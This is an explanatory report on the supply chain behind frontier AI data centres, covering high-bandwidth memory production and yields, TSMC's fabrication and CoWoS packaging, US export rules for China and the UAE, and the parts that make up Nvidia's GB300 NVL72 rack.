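# Compute supply chains for frontier AI: how a few factories supply data centres in the US, China and the Gulf

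## What is the supply chain behind a frontier AI data centre?

A frontier AI data centre is a building or campus that holds tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors and runs them together to train and operate the largest AI models. The processors are GPUs (graphics processing units). Most of them come from Nvidia, an American company that designs chips but has other companies make them. The memory comes mostly from South Korea. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors and joins them to the memory, and contract manufacturers build the finished chips into cabinets called racks. The hardware then goes to customers in the United States, the Gulf and, within limits that the US government has changed several times since 2022, China. Nearly all the chipmaking therefore happens in East Asia, while the US Commerce Department has a say over where much of the output goes.

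### From wafer to finished chip

The supply chain begins with wafers, which are silicon discs 30 cm across. A factory builds many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, layer by layer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Some wafers yield memory dies and others processor dies. For Nvidia's chips, different companies make the two in different plants.

Three companies make the memory used in leading AI chips, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. They are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. The companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking 8 or 12 memory dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips use HBM3E, and Rubin, Blackwell's successor, uses the newer HBM4.

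Makers stack memory chips mostly because there is little space beside the processor, as Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, written for the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis. A GPU can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and HBM moves data quickly through more than 1,000 wires between each HBM3E stack and the processor. An ordinary circuit board has no room for wiring that dense, and longer wires would slow the data and use more power, so the stacks have to sit right against the processor's edge. Two of its four edges already carry other traffic off the chip, which leaves little room to spread memory sideways, so the makers build upwards. HBM is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that it made up about two-thirds of the four largest US chip designers' spending on components by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024.

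The processor wafers come from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations with its 4-nanometre technology and Rubin with its 3-nanometre technology. These numbers are labels for manufacturing generations and no longer measure any particular part of the chip. The machines that print circuits onto a wafer expose one patch at a time, and a die cannot be larger than the patch. Nvidia reached this limit with Blackwell. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how each Blackwell GPU gets round it by using two dies with a fast link between them. Rubin GPUs also use two linked dies.

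Packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring fine enough for the thousand-wire connections between them. The H200, the best of the Hopper chips, has one processor die and six HBM stacks, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a policy paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. People in the trade call the whole package, memory included, a "GPU" or "chip". TSMC also does most of its packaging in Taiwan, so a memory stack made in Korea normally has to go there before an AI company can use it.

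### From chip to running rack

To work, a packaged GPU needs power, cooling, an ordinary processor to send it tasks, and links to other GPUs. Taiwanese contract manufacturers, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, mount the GPUs on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. Nvidia's main product for its largest customers is now the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work as one system. Older chips such as the H200 more often ship in eight-GPU servers, which customers install in their own racks.

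Some finished racks go to sites across the United States, for campuses such as Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners. Others go to Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati AI company G42 is building a campus. H200 chips bound for China have to pass through the United States first, even though TSMC makes them in nearby Taiwan. This is because of a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers such sales on their merits only if the chips are shipped from US territory, after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample of each shipment. The chips also incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

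The data centre's operator handles the last stage. This may be a large cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle, or a specialist such as CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out GPUs. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are ready to install, but cautions that bringing them online can take more time.

The industry measures data centres by electricity supply, in megawatts (millions of watts), more often than by floor area. The computing load is the power that the servers and network equipment draw. Cooling and power conversion add to this, and a headline figure for a campus may or may not include them. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips. SemiAnalysis lists a version of the B200, a Blackwell chip, that runs at 1,200 watts. At about 2,400 watts per chip including overheads, one megawatt runs a little over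 400 of them, and a campus of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would run about 415,000, enough to fill some 5,800 NVL72 racks.

### How far one line feeds everyone

Several production lines supply AI data centres in the US, China and the Gulf. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron each run their own plants, and once TSMC has patterned a wafer with H200 dies, the wafer cannot be used for Blackwell chips. Nvidia also shares these suppliers with its rival AMD, and with Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own data centres.

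Three memory makers and one foundry supply nearly every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, and still take 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output even after TSMC expanded it. The same four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, because phones, PCs and networking chips need it too. An AI chip designer short of wafers could therefore try to outbid a phone maker, but one short of HBM or packaging was mostly competing with other AI chip designers.

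The same plants can also supply different chips. The Institute for Progress points out that Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, wafer and packaging capacity, so an H200 for a Chinese buyer and a B300 for an American one may draw on the same scarce inputs months before either chip is made.

China's domestic chain is the main exception. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and the memory maker CXMT is working on HBM. The volumes are small. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress expected China's 2026 output of AI chips to reach 1–2% of "US production", presumably meaning chips that American companies design and TSMC makes.

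### The chips, and who may have them

US export rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Multiplying by the length puts different chips on one scale, since a chip usually does twice as many calculations when the numbers are half as long. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The news explainer *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the same figure for the H200 and 2,368 for the H20, a cut-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

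The same calculation works for some Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis gives the B200 2,250 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, for a TPP of 36,000, and the version in liquid-cooled GB200 racks 2,500 trillion, for a TPP of 40,000. The B300 is an exception because, according to the Institute for Progress, it is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than the usual twice. The rules count whichever number length gives the highest score, so if the B300 matches the GB200 version at 8 bits, its TPP is about 60,000. The estimate for Rubin is less certain. GPULoans' hardware listing *NVIDIA Rubin R100* gives 50,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second, for a TPP of 200,000, while the 8-bit speed in Nvidia's early rack plans suggests a figure closer to 130,000.

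TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, so BIS's January 2026 rule for China caps both TPP, at 21,000, and memory bandwidth, at 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both caps, while the B200 and B300 are far above the TPP cap.

The foreign direct product rule lets the US government control sales of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with Korean memory. Export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the country. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extend it to goods made abroad if they are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if they are made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip plants rely on American machines, and chip designers on American software, so a GPU from Taiwan qualifies wherever its memory was made. An earlier version of the rule for AI chips applied only to those bound for listed countries or for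 companies headquartered in China and similar places. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that BIS has now kept a version with worldwide scope. The rule does not by itself block a sale, but the seller must check whether the particular chip, buyer and destination require an export licence, which is BIS's permission for that transaction. Some sales need no licence. For others, BIS either judges each application case by case or starts from a presumption of denial, which means the applicant should expect a refusal.

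The position in early December 2026 was as follows. The years show when each chip came out, and the TPP figures for the B300 and Rubin are the estimates above.

| Chip | Generation, year | Memory | TPP | US | China | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, 2024 | 96 GB | 2,368 | Yes | Licence, case by case | Yes, for approved entities |
| H200 | Hopper, 2024 | 141 GB | 15,840 | Yes | Licence, case by case | Yes, for approved entities |
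| B200 | Blackwell, 2024 | 192 GB | 36,000–40,000 | Yes | Presumed denied | Yes, for approved entities |
| B300 | Blackwell, 2025 | 288 GB | about 60,000 | Yes | Presumed denied | Yes, for approved entities |
| Rubin | Rubin, 2026 | 288 GB | about 130,000–200,000 | Yes | Presumed denied | Yes, for approved entities |

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July BIS rule in the Federal Register, lists the approved entities for the UAE. The list covers the country's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence for advanced chips.

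The Chinese entries show what may be sold, which can differ from what is sold. Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing has also restricted imports of the H200.

Export controls depend on who owns a data centre as well as where it is. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. As a result, BIS will consider licences for H200s going to buyers inside China case by case, but it presumes denial if the same chips are going to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

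Since 19 November BIS has also required a licence for chips bound for any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That threshold equals about 750 H200s, or about 200 B300s, which would fill fewer than three NVL72 racks. Approved entities in the UAE are not exempt, because BIS made the new requirement an end-use control, and the July rule keeps those controls in force for them.

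## How is high-bandwidth memory made, and who makes it?

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from dies of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. HBM dies store data in the same way as ordinary DRAM, but the makers also run wires straight through them, grind them very thin and stack them. Most of the extra cost and most of the failures come from these steps.

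### From memory wafer to finished stack

The plant first builds memory circuits on a wafer, much as it would for a server's memory. It then adds through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical wires that carry data and power between the layers. Patel and colleagues describe how the plant etches narrow holes into the silicon, coats them and fills them with metal. The holes stop partway through the wafer, so the plant fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds down the wafer's back and etches a little further until the ends of the wires show. It also puts tiny solder bumps on both faces of the wafer to join each die to its neighbours. Dies meant for the top of a stack need bumps on only one face and no vertical wires, because nothing sits above them.

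Grinding also keeps the finished stack short enough to be level with the processor beside it. A standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick, but JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, used to limit stacks to 720 micrometres. With 12 memory dies and a base die, that leaves about 55 micrometres per layer, including solder, and the top die has to be thicker than the others to survive packaging. JEDEC has since raised the limit to 775 micrometres, which makes room for 16 layers. Thin dies warp and crack easily, so stacks with more layers are harder to make even when they fit.

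The makers join the dies in different ways. SK hynix uses mass reflow moulded underfill (MR-MUF), which melts the solder in a whole batch of stacks at once, then fills the gaps between the dies with a moulding compound in a single step. Samsung and Micron put a non-conductive film between the dies, and press and heat the stack again for every layer they add. Pressing helps to hold the dies steady, but the force can damage the bumps. SK hynix's method is faster, and its compound carries heat away better, which is important because DRAM copes badly with heat. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in large cloud companies' data.

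With either method, a machine called a bonder has to place each die to within a few micrometres, because the vertical wires are only about 40 micrometres apart. Until recently, the Korean firm Hanmi had a near monopoly on HBM bonders. In April 2025, after SK hynix placed a large order with a rival, Hanmi pulled its service engineers out of SK hynix's plants. Patel and colleagues judged that SK hynix could have kept shipping HBM for only weeks or months without the engineers. SK hynix then gave Hanmi a small order, and the engineers came back.

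Once the memory dies are on their base die, the maker tests the finished stack and sends it off for packaging.

### Why HBM uses so much silicon

The vertical wires take up space that could otherwise hold data. Patel and colleagues report that an SK hynix DDR4 die (ordinary memory for servers and PCs) stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 die stores 0.16. One gigabyte (8 gigabits) therefore takes about 27 square millimetres of silicon as DDR4 and 50 as HBM3, not counting the dies lost in stacking.

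HBM and ordinary memory therefore compete for the same wafers, and a maker that switches a line to HBM gives up roughly twice as many gigabytes as it gains. Most of the line stays the same, but the plant needs extra machines to make the vertical wires, and Patel and colleagues call these machines the main bottleneck in converting a line. Switching back to ordinary memory is easier. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports, citing the market research firm TrendForce, that SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary memory in 2026 when its HBM4 was late in passing a customer's tests.

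Ordinary memory has also become a tempting alternative to making HBM. The market research firm Counterpoint Research found that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while DDR memory revenue grew by 500% (조, *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*). As a result, HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell during an HBM shortage.

### One bad layer, and the arithmetic of yield

If one layer in a stack fails, the maker usually loses the good dies bonded to it, so it tests dies before stacking them. Without testing, if 5% of dies were faulty, only 54% (0.95¹²) of 12-layer stacks would have no faulty dies.

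Bonding adds its own losses. A stack of 8 memory dies on a base die needs 8 bonds. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of these stacks will be bonded successfully (0.99 to the 8th power). With 12 memory dies, the figure falls to 89%. (Patel and colleagues use the same example but print 87% for the taller stack, which looks like a slip.) They also warn that real stacks do worse than this because small flaws add up, so that a slight tilt that is harmless over a few layers can ruin the alignment higher up.

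Cumulative yield is the product of the yields at each stage. In a hypothetical example, 80% of the memory dies pass their test, 89% of the stacks survive bonding and 91% of those pass the final test. The cumulative yield is then 0.80 × 0.89 × 0.91, or about 65%, so a plant that starts enough silicon for 1,000 stacks ends up with about 650 it can sell.

At a cumulative yield of 60%, the same silicon would have given 600 stacks. The rise of five percentage points therefore gives 50 more good stacks, an increase of 8.3%, from the same wafers and machines. If the plant's total costs stay the same, each good stack also costs nearly 8% less. For a company that has sold everything it can make, raising yield by a few points is the quickest way to add capacity.

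### What yields do the makers get?

Nobody outside the companies knows HBM4 yields for certain. In early November, 조 of the Korean news agency Newspim put SK hynix's yield in the mid-60s per cent. Six days later, *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (杨, 2026) relayed a report from the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that it had passed 70%, and noted that SK hynix had published no figure. A German investor page, *SK Hynix Aktie Prognose* (2026), cites industry estimates of around 80%.

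Samsung's reported yield is higher. *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026) reports that it had reached almost 80% by August. The investor page cites a Korean newspaper's report that it was below 60% when production started in February. Samsung has said only that its yield is stable.

The figures may disagree partly because they cover different stages. The mid-60s figure is a cumulative yield, from the memory wafer to the final test. A maker with a yield of 80% on its wafers and another 80% from there to the finished stack would have a cumulative yield of 64%, so either "80%" or "mid-60s" could fairly describe it. A Samsung figure of 80% therefore does not show that Samsung's yield is higher than SK hynix's unless both numbers cover the same stages.

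SK hynix's own statements are more careful but vaguer. On its 28 October earnings call, the company told analysts that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised its target, according to 이 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 적층 단수 하향, 주문이 공급 2배 상회 영향"*. It also claimed yields among the best in the industry at both the wafer stage and the "back end", meaning bumping, stacking and the final test combined.

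Samsung took a bigger technical risk than its competitors with HBM4 by building the memory dies with its newest DRAM process, 1c. Competitors stayed at first with the older 1b process they had used for HBM3E (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). A newer process packs more data into the same area and uses less power, but early yields are usually poor. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues ranked Samsung's HBM yields below those of SK hynix and Micron, so a yield of 80%, even on a generous measure, would be a large improvement in a year.

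### Market shares

서's *삼성전자, HBM 점유율 33%로 '껑충'…SK하이닉스와 격차 좁혔다* gives Counterpoint Research's figures for each company's share of HBM revenue in the last five quarters available. The figures are rounded, so the last row adds up to 101%.

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
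| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Samsung started selling HBM4 in February 2026, while SK hynix's version was delayed. TrendForce attributed the delay to problems with the timing of data signals, which held up a customer's approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. Most HBM revenue in the second quarter still came from HBM3E, so the table mostly reflects the market before competition over HBM4.

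The evidence on who led in the third quarter conflicts. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, which would put Samsung first for the first time in the current boom. Samsung said on 29 October that its HBM share had reached roughly the level of its share of all DRAM, which Counterpoint puts at 38%. If Micron kept its 18%, Bernstein's figures imply about 44% for Samsung and 38% for SK hynix, while Samsung's statement implies the reverse. Bernstein worked from Korean export statistics by province, which are an indirect measure and can swing a lot within a quarter. Exports from SK hynix's two provinces, for example, nearly doubled from August to September. In November, 조 reported that most people in the industry still expected SK hynix to come first.

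Counterpoint expects Samsung to lead the HBM market in 2027. The Swiss bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will account for 41% of HBM shipments that year and SK hynix 39%, measured by storage capacity.

CXMT of China has also made HBM3E in small quantities, according to Segye Ilbo's *삼성 약진에 中 CXMT 진출… HBM시장 요동*. US rules ban sales of separate HBM stacks to Chinese buyers.

### The plants

SK hynix makes HBM in South Korea, at its headquarters in Icheon, south-east of Seoul, and at Cheongju, further south. Samsung assembles its stacks in South Chungcheong province and makes HBM4 base dies on its 4-nanometre lines at Pyeongtaek. The base dies take up at least half of the capacity of those lines, or about 15,000 wafers a month, according to an industry estimate in Hardwareluxx's *Samsung* (2026). Some of the finished memory goes to Malaysia instead of straight to Taiwan. Malaysia took 22% of South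 Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, and Bernstein thinks SK hynix shipped most of that.

Micron, the smallest of the three, has less room to grow quickly. In June it told investors that it had shipped more than $1 billion of HBM4 and was aiming for an HBM share close to its share of all DRAM, then about 22%. 김 (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”*, calls capacity Micron's greatest weakness. Micron expects a packaging plant in Singapore to add to its HBM output in the first half of 2027. It has also moved up the first shipments from a new plant in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the end of 2027 to the middle of that year.

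SK hynix is raising HBM4 output at its M15X plant in Cheongju, which it plans to run at maximum capacity by the end of the year (SK hynix, 2026). It began shipping 12-layer HBM4 stacks to Nvidia in volume at the end of June, before that ramp was complete, according to Wang (2026), who cites the Korean outlet The Bell. The company expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter, and M15X is a large part of the reason.

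Once M15X is full, the next big increase has to come from Yongin, a new site south of Seoul. SK hynix had built about 89% of the first plant there when reporters toured it for Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix's $655 million chip test bed*. The company now plans to open the first cleanroom, the dust-free hall where the machines go, in February 2027, three months earlier than planned. It plans three more plants on the site by 2033, for a total of 1.2 to 1.44 million wafers a month. These plants will make DRAM, and SK hynix can decide later how much of it becomes HBM.

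It is less clear how soon Yongin will help. SK hynix speaks of full-scale operation in 2027, while Counterpoint does not expect the industry's large new plants to start running until 2028. When SK hynix announced in June that it had brought the Yongin schedule forward by 12 years, it warned that supply would still fall short of demand for AI memory (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

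### Requests, contracts and Nvidia

SK hynix told analysts on 28 October that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. SK hynix has an interest in looking indispensable, and buyers in a shortage sometimes ask for more than they need. But the claim is more believable because some customers have begun asking for shorter stacks, which SK hynix says they want so they can spread scarce memory across more GPUs. The same 24 memory dies make two 12-layer stacks or three 8-layer ones. In HBM4E, the version that follows HBM4, each die holds more data, which makes up for much of the capacity a stack loses by having fewer layers. However, making more stacks takes more base dies and more packaging work.

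SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers, covering more than half of its total production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices under these agreements can move with the market within an agreed range. The company says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes demand still under discussion as well as signed contracts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

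Nvidia has the most visible of these relationships. In July it announced a partnership with SK Group, SK hynix's parent, that the two valued at more than $500 billion. The deal covers AI data centres and a long-term supply of next-generation memory, according to Chen (2026), *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM*. The two sides signed letters of intent, which normally don't commit anyone to a particular purchase, so the $500 billion figure is a poor guide to how much memory Nvidia will get.

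SK hynix's largest customer, presumably Nvidia, bought 34.98 trillion won ($26.2 billion) of its products in the first nine months of 2026, about double the amount a year earlier. But that customer's share of SK hynix's sales fell from 27% to 14.8% because sales to everyone else grew faster, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* reports. The same article raises doubts about how firm the companies' supply contracts are. SK hynix and Samsung both state in their quarterly reports that volumes and delivery dates can change, and Nvidia has told US regulators that it can cancel or reschedule some of its commitments before it places formal orders.

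Nvidia also buys from all three makers. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in June that all three had qualified to supply HBM4 and were producing it. It is not known how Nvidia has divided the orders for Rubin. Early reports put SK hynix's share at about two-thirds, and later ones put Samsung ahead on the versions made for Rubin.

### The base die moves to TSMC

SK hynix mostly made its own base dies for HBM3E, but it turned to TSMC for HBM4 because the base die now has much more to do. An HBM4 stack exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 connections, twice as many as before, and handling them well takes the kind of circuitry found in processors. *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* (Shilov, 2024) explains that memory plants cannot make such circuits economically, if at all. So every HBM4 stack from SK hynix already contains a TSMC die when it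 reaches TSMC's packaging line. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own foundry.

In August 2026 Nvidia unveiled NVHBM, its own design for a base die. It moves the memory controller, the circuit that manages traffic to and from memory, from the GPU into the base die. The design has up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E and uses 15% less power, according to World Journal's *傳Nvidia要求自家HBM基礎晶粒 須用台積製程 三星配合*. Nvidia has asked all three memory makers to have these base dies made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Samsung has agreed but will keep making its own base dies for standard HBM and for other customers, according to The Business Times' *Samsung to use TSMC tech for Nvidia's next-generation memory chips*, which relays a Korean newspaper report.

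One reason for choosing TSMC is yield, which outsiders put above 90% at 3 nanometres, against about 60% for Samsung's closest equivalent. The other is Nvidia's bargaining power. Today each maker's stack has its own base die, and Nvidia has to test each version separately. If every maker used the same base die, Nvidia would have less to test, as Hardwareluxx's *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden* points out, and could move orders between SK hynix, Samsung and Micron more easily. The memory makers would lose part of what sets their products apart. A former SK hynix executive quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *'No permanent friends'* fears that Samsung and SK hynix could become subcontractors supplying only the memory cells.

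That fear seems premature while memory is this scarce. Being able to switch suppliers helps a buyer little if every supplier has sold out. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027, and SK hynix has settled its 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers, on terms that it says fully reflect HBM4's higher value, 이 reports in *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담"*. The makers also have other large buyers, and one Korean analyst expects Google to account for 37% of HBM demand in 2027, compared with 38% for Nvidia. A common base die would give Nvidia much more leverage if supply caught up with demand. SK hynix does not expect that before 2030, but SemiAnalysis recently cut its forecast of HBM demand in 2028 by about 30%.

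NVHBM would also make Nvidia more dependent on TSMC. TSMC already makes Rubin's processor dies on its 3-nanometre lines, so the new base dies would compete with Nvidia's GPUs for wafers. Samsung is studying whether its foundry could make some of the base dies if TSMC runs short.

Stacking the dies may be a bigger challenge for the memory makers. Once stacks reach about 20 layers, makers will probably need hybrid bonding, which saves height by joining the dies directly, without solder bumps. Kwon Seok-joon, a chemical engineer at Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul, argues that the Korean firms must be able to do this in volume before TSMC can. Patel and colleagues are less sure that hybrid bonding will arrive soon, because good yields are already hard to get with only two layers and the industry has repeatedly put it off to the next generation.

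## How do memory and processors become a Blackwell rack?

After passing its last test, an HBM stack still has to be joined to a processor. The GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, is a clear example of the rest of the process. It contains 72 B300 GPUs (also called Blackwell Ultra), which carry 576 HBM stacks in total, and 36 Grace processors, general-purpose chips that assign work to the GPUs.

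### The processor dies

Each B300 has two processor dies with a total of 208 billion transistors, according to Nvidia, 2.6 times as many as a Hopper GPU. TSMC makes the dies with 4NP, a version of its 4-nanometre process, mostly in Tainan in southern Taiwan.

A rack needs 144 working dies, each close to the printing limit, which TSMC puts at about 830 square millimetres. Roughly 60 whole dies of that size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 85% of dies at these advanced generations work, with lower rates for larger dies. At those rates a wafer gives 30 to 50 good dies, so one rack needs three to five wafers. Epoch AI puts the price of a 4-nanometre wafer at about $18,500, so the processor silicon in a rack costs roughly $55,000 to $95,000. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on AI systems, relays a rumoured price of $3.7–4 million for the whole rack. If that is right, the processor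 wafers account for about 2% of the rack's price.

TSMC also makes Blackwell dies at Fab 21, its plant near Phoenix, Arizona. It was increasing output of Blackwell wafers there by October 2025, as Marquez (2025) reported in *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*. On 27 July 2026, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the plant had produced its first dies for the GB300, which would be flown to Taiwan for packaging.

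In December, TSMC still did all its advanced packaging in Asia, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, so a die made in Arizona for an American data centre had to cross the Pacific and come back. The American packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona that could shorten the trip, but I-Connect007, a trade publisher, did not expect it to open before 2027 or 2028.

The number of Nvidia dies that come from Arizona is unclear. Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Successfully Ships First Batch* put the site's first batch at 20,000 wafers, but Nvidia shared those with AMD and Apple. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026, although most of its chips are far smaller than a Blackwell die.

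### Two dies and eight stacks in one package

The name "chip on wafer on substrate" describes the order of the work. TSMC first tests the processor wafers and cuts them into dies, which takes one to four weeks in Epoch AI's model. It also prepares the interposers, many to a wafer. In the "chip on wafer" stage, machines set two processor dies and eight HBM stacks on each interposer and bond them through solder micro-bumps 30 to 60 micrometres apart.

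Next, TSMC grinds the underside of the wafer until the ends of its vertical wires show, much as the memory makers do with HBM. It then adds a coarser set of solder bumps to that side and cuts the wafer into separate modules, according to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server board to use them. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* lists the last steps as encapsulation, testing and attaching the parts that carry heat away.

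Hopper GPUs sit on a solid sheet of silicon called an interposer, but Blackwell is too big for that to work well. Its two dies of up to 830 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 millimetres would cover about 2,600 square millimetres even with no gaps between them. The printing machines would need more than three patches to cover that area, and each extra patch adds silicon in which a flaw can spoil the whole interposer. Chip Scale Review (2023) reported that losses were too high at three patches and that TSMC would recommend a different design. TSMC later extended solid interposers to 3.3 patches, but it uses the new design, CoWoS-L, for the B200 and B300.

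CoWoS-L replaces most of the silicon sheet with layers of copper wiring. Small silicon bridges inside those layers provide the very fine wiring needed between the two processor dies and between the processor and its memory. A flaw in one bridge wastes only a small piece of silicon. The link between the two processor dies carries 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for software to treat the pair as one GPU. TSMC has made CoWoS-L packages in volume since 2024, at a size of 3.5 patches, or about 2,900 square millimetres.

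Large packages also tend to warp. Silicon expands less than the substrate when heated, so the module can bend while the solder sets and leave some bumps unconnected. Epoch AI notes that CoWoS-L yields started low, but a change to one of the masks (the stencils for printing circuits) had solved the problem by late 2024. It still assumes yields slightly below the 95–99% of the older solid-silicon version.

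### What a failed package costs

When packaging fails, the two processor dies and all eight HBM stacks usually go to scrap, because nobody can remove the good parts. As with memory stacks, bonding can ruin parts that passed their tests. If each of the ten parts had a 99.5% chance of bonding properly, all ten would bond properly in only about 95% of packages (0.995¹⁰).

Epoch AI accounts for these losses by dividing the number of stacks in the finished GPUs by the packaging yield. At a yield of 95%, TSMC would need about 606 stacks to fill a rack that holds 576. The 30 lost stacks would contain 360 memory dies that had passed every test at SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. At a yield of 90%, TSMC would need 640 stacks.

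Memory makes up most of the cost of a packaging failure. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $31.5 billion on HBM for their AI chips, $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging and $7 billion on processor wafers. Each dollar of packaging therefore put about $3.80 of memory and 85 cents of processor silicon at risk. In a shortage the loss is larger, because a chip designer may be unable to buy replacement stacks that quarter.

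### Boards, trays and links

Nvidia's basic board, which it calls a "superchip", has one Grace processor and two B300s with a fast link between them. Two of these boards go into a compute tray, a flat server about 44 millimetres high that weighs 29 kg, according to *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*, a product guide from the server maker Lenovo. The tray also holds four network chips, storage drives and coolant pipes.

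The Grace processors use LPDDR5X, the low-power type of memory found in phones. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron also make this memory. A rack holds 17 terabytes of it and 20 terabytes of HBM.

| Part | In each compute tray | In the rack |
|---|---|---|
| B300 GPUs | 4 | 72 |
| Processor dies in those GPUs | 8 | 144 |
| HBM3E stacks | 32 | 576 |
| Memory dies in those stacks | 384 | 6,912 |
| Grace processors | 2 | 36 |
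| Network chips | 4 | 72 |
| Compute trays | – | 18 |
| NVLink switch trays | – | 9 |
| Power shelves | – | 6 or 8 |

The stack count is based on eight stacks per GPU, each with 12 memory dies on top of a base die. At 288 gigabytes per GPU, the rack should have 20.7 terabytes of HBM, but Nvidia rounds this to 20. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists only 278 gigabytes per GPU as usable, or almost exactly 20 terabytes per rack.

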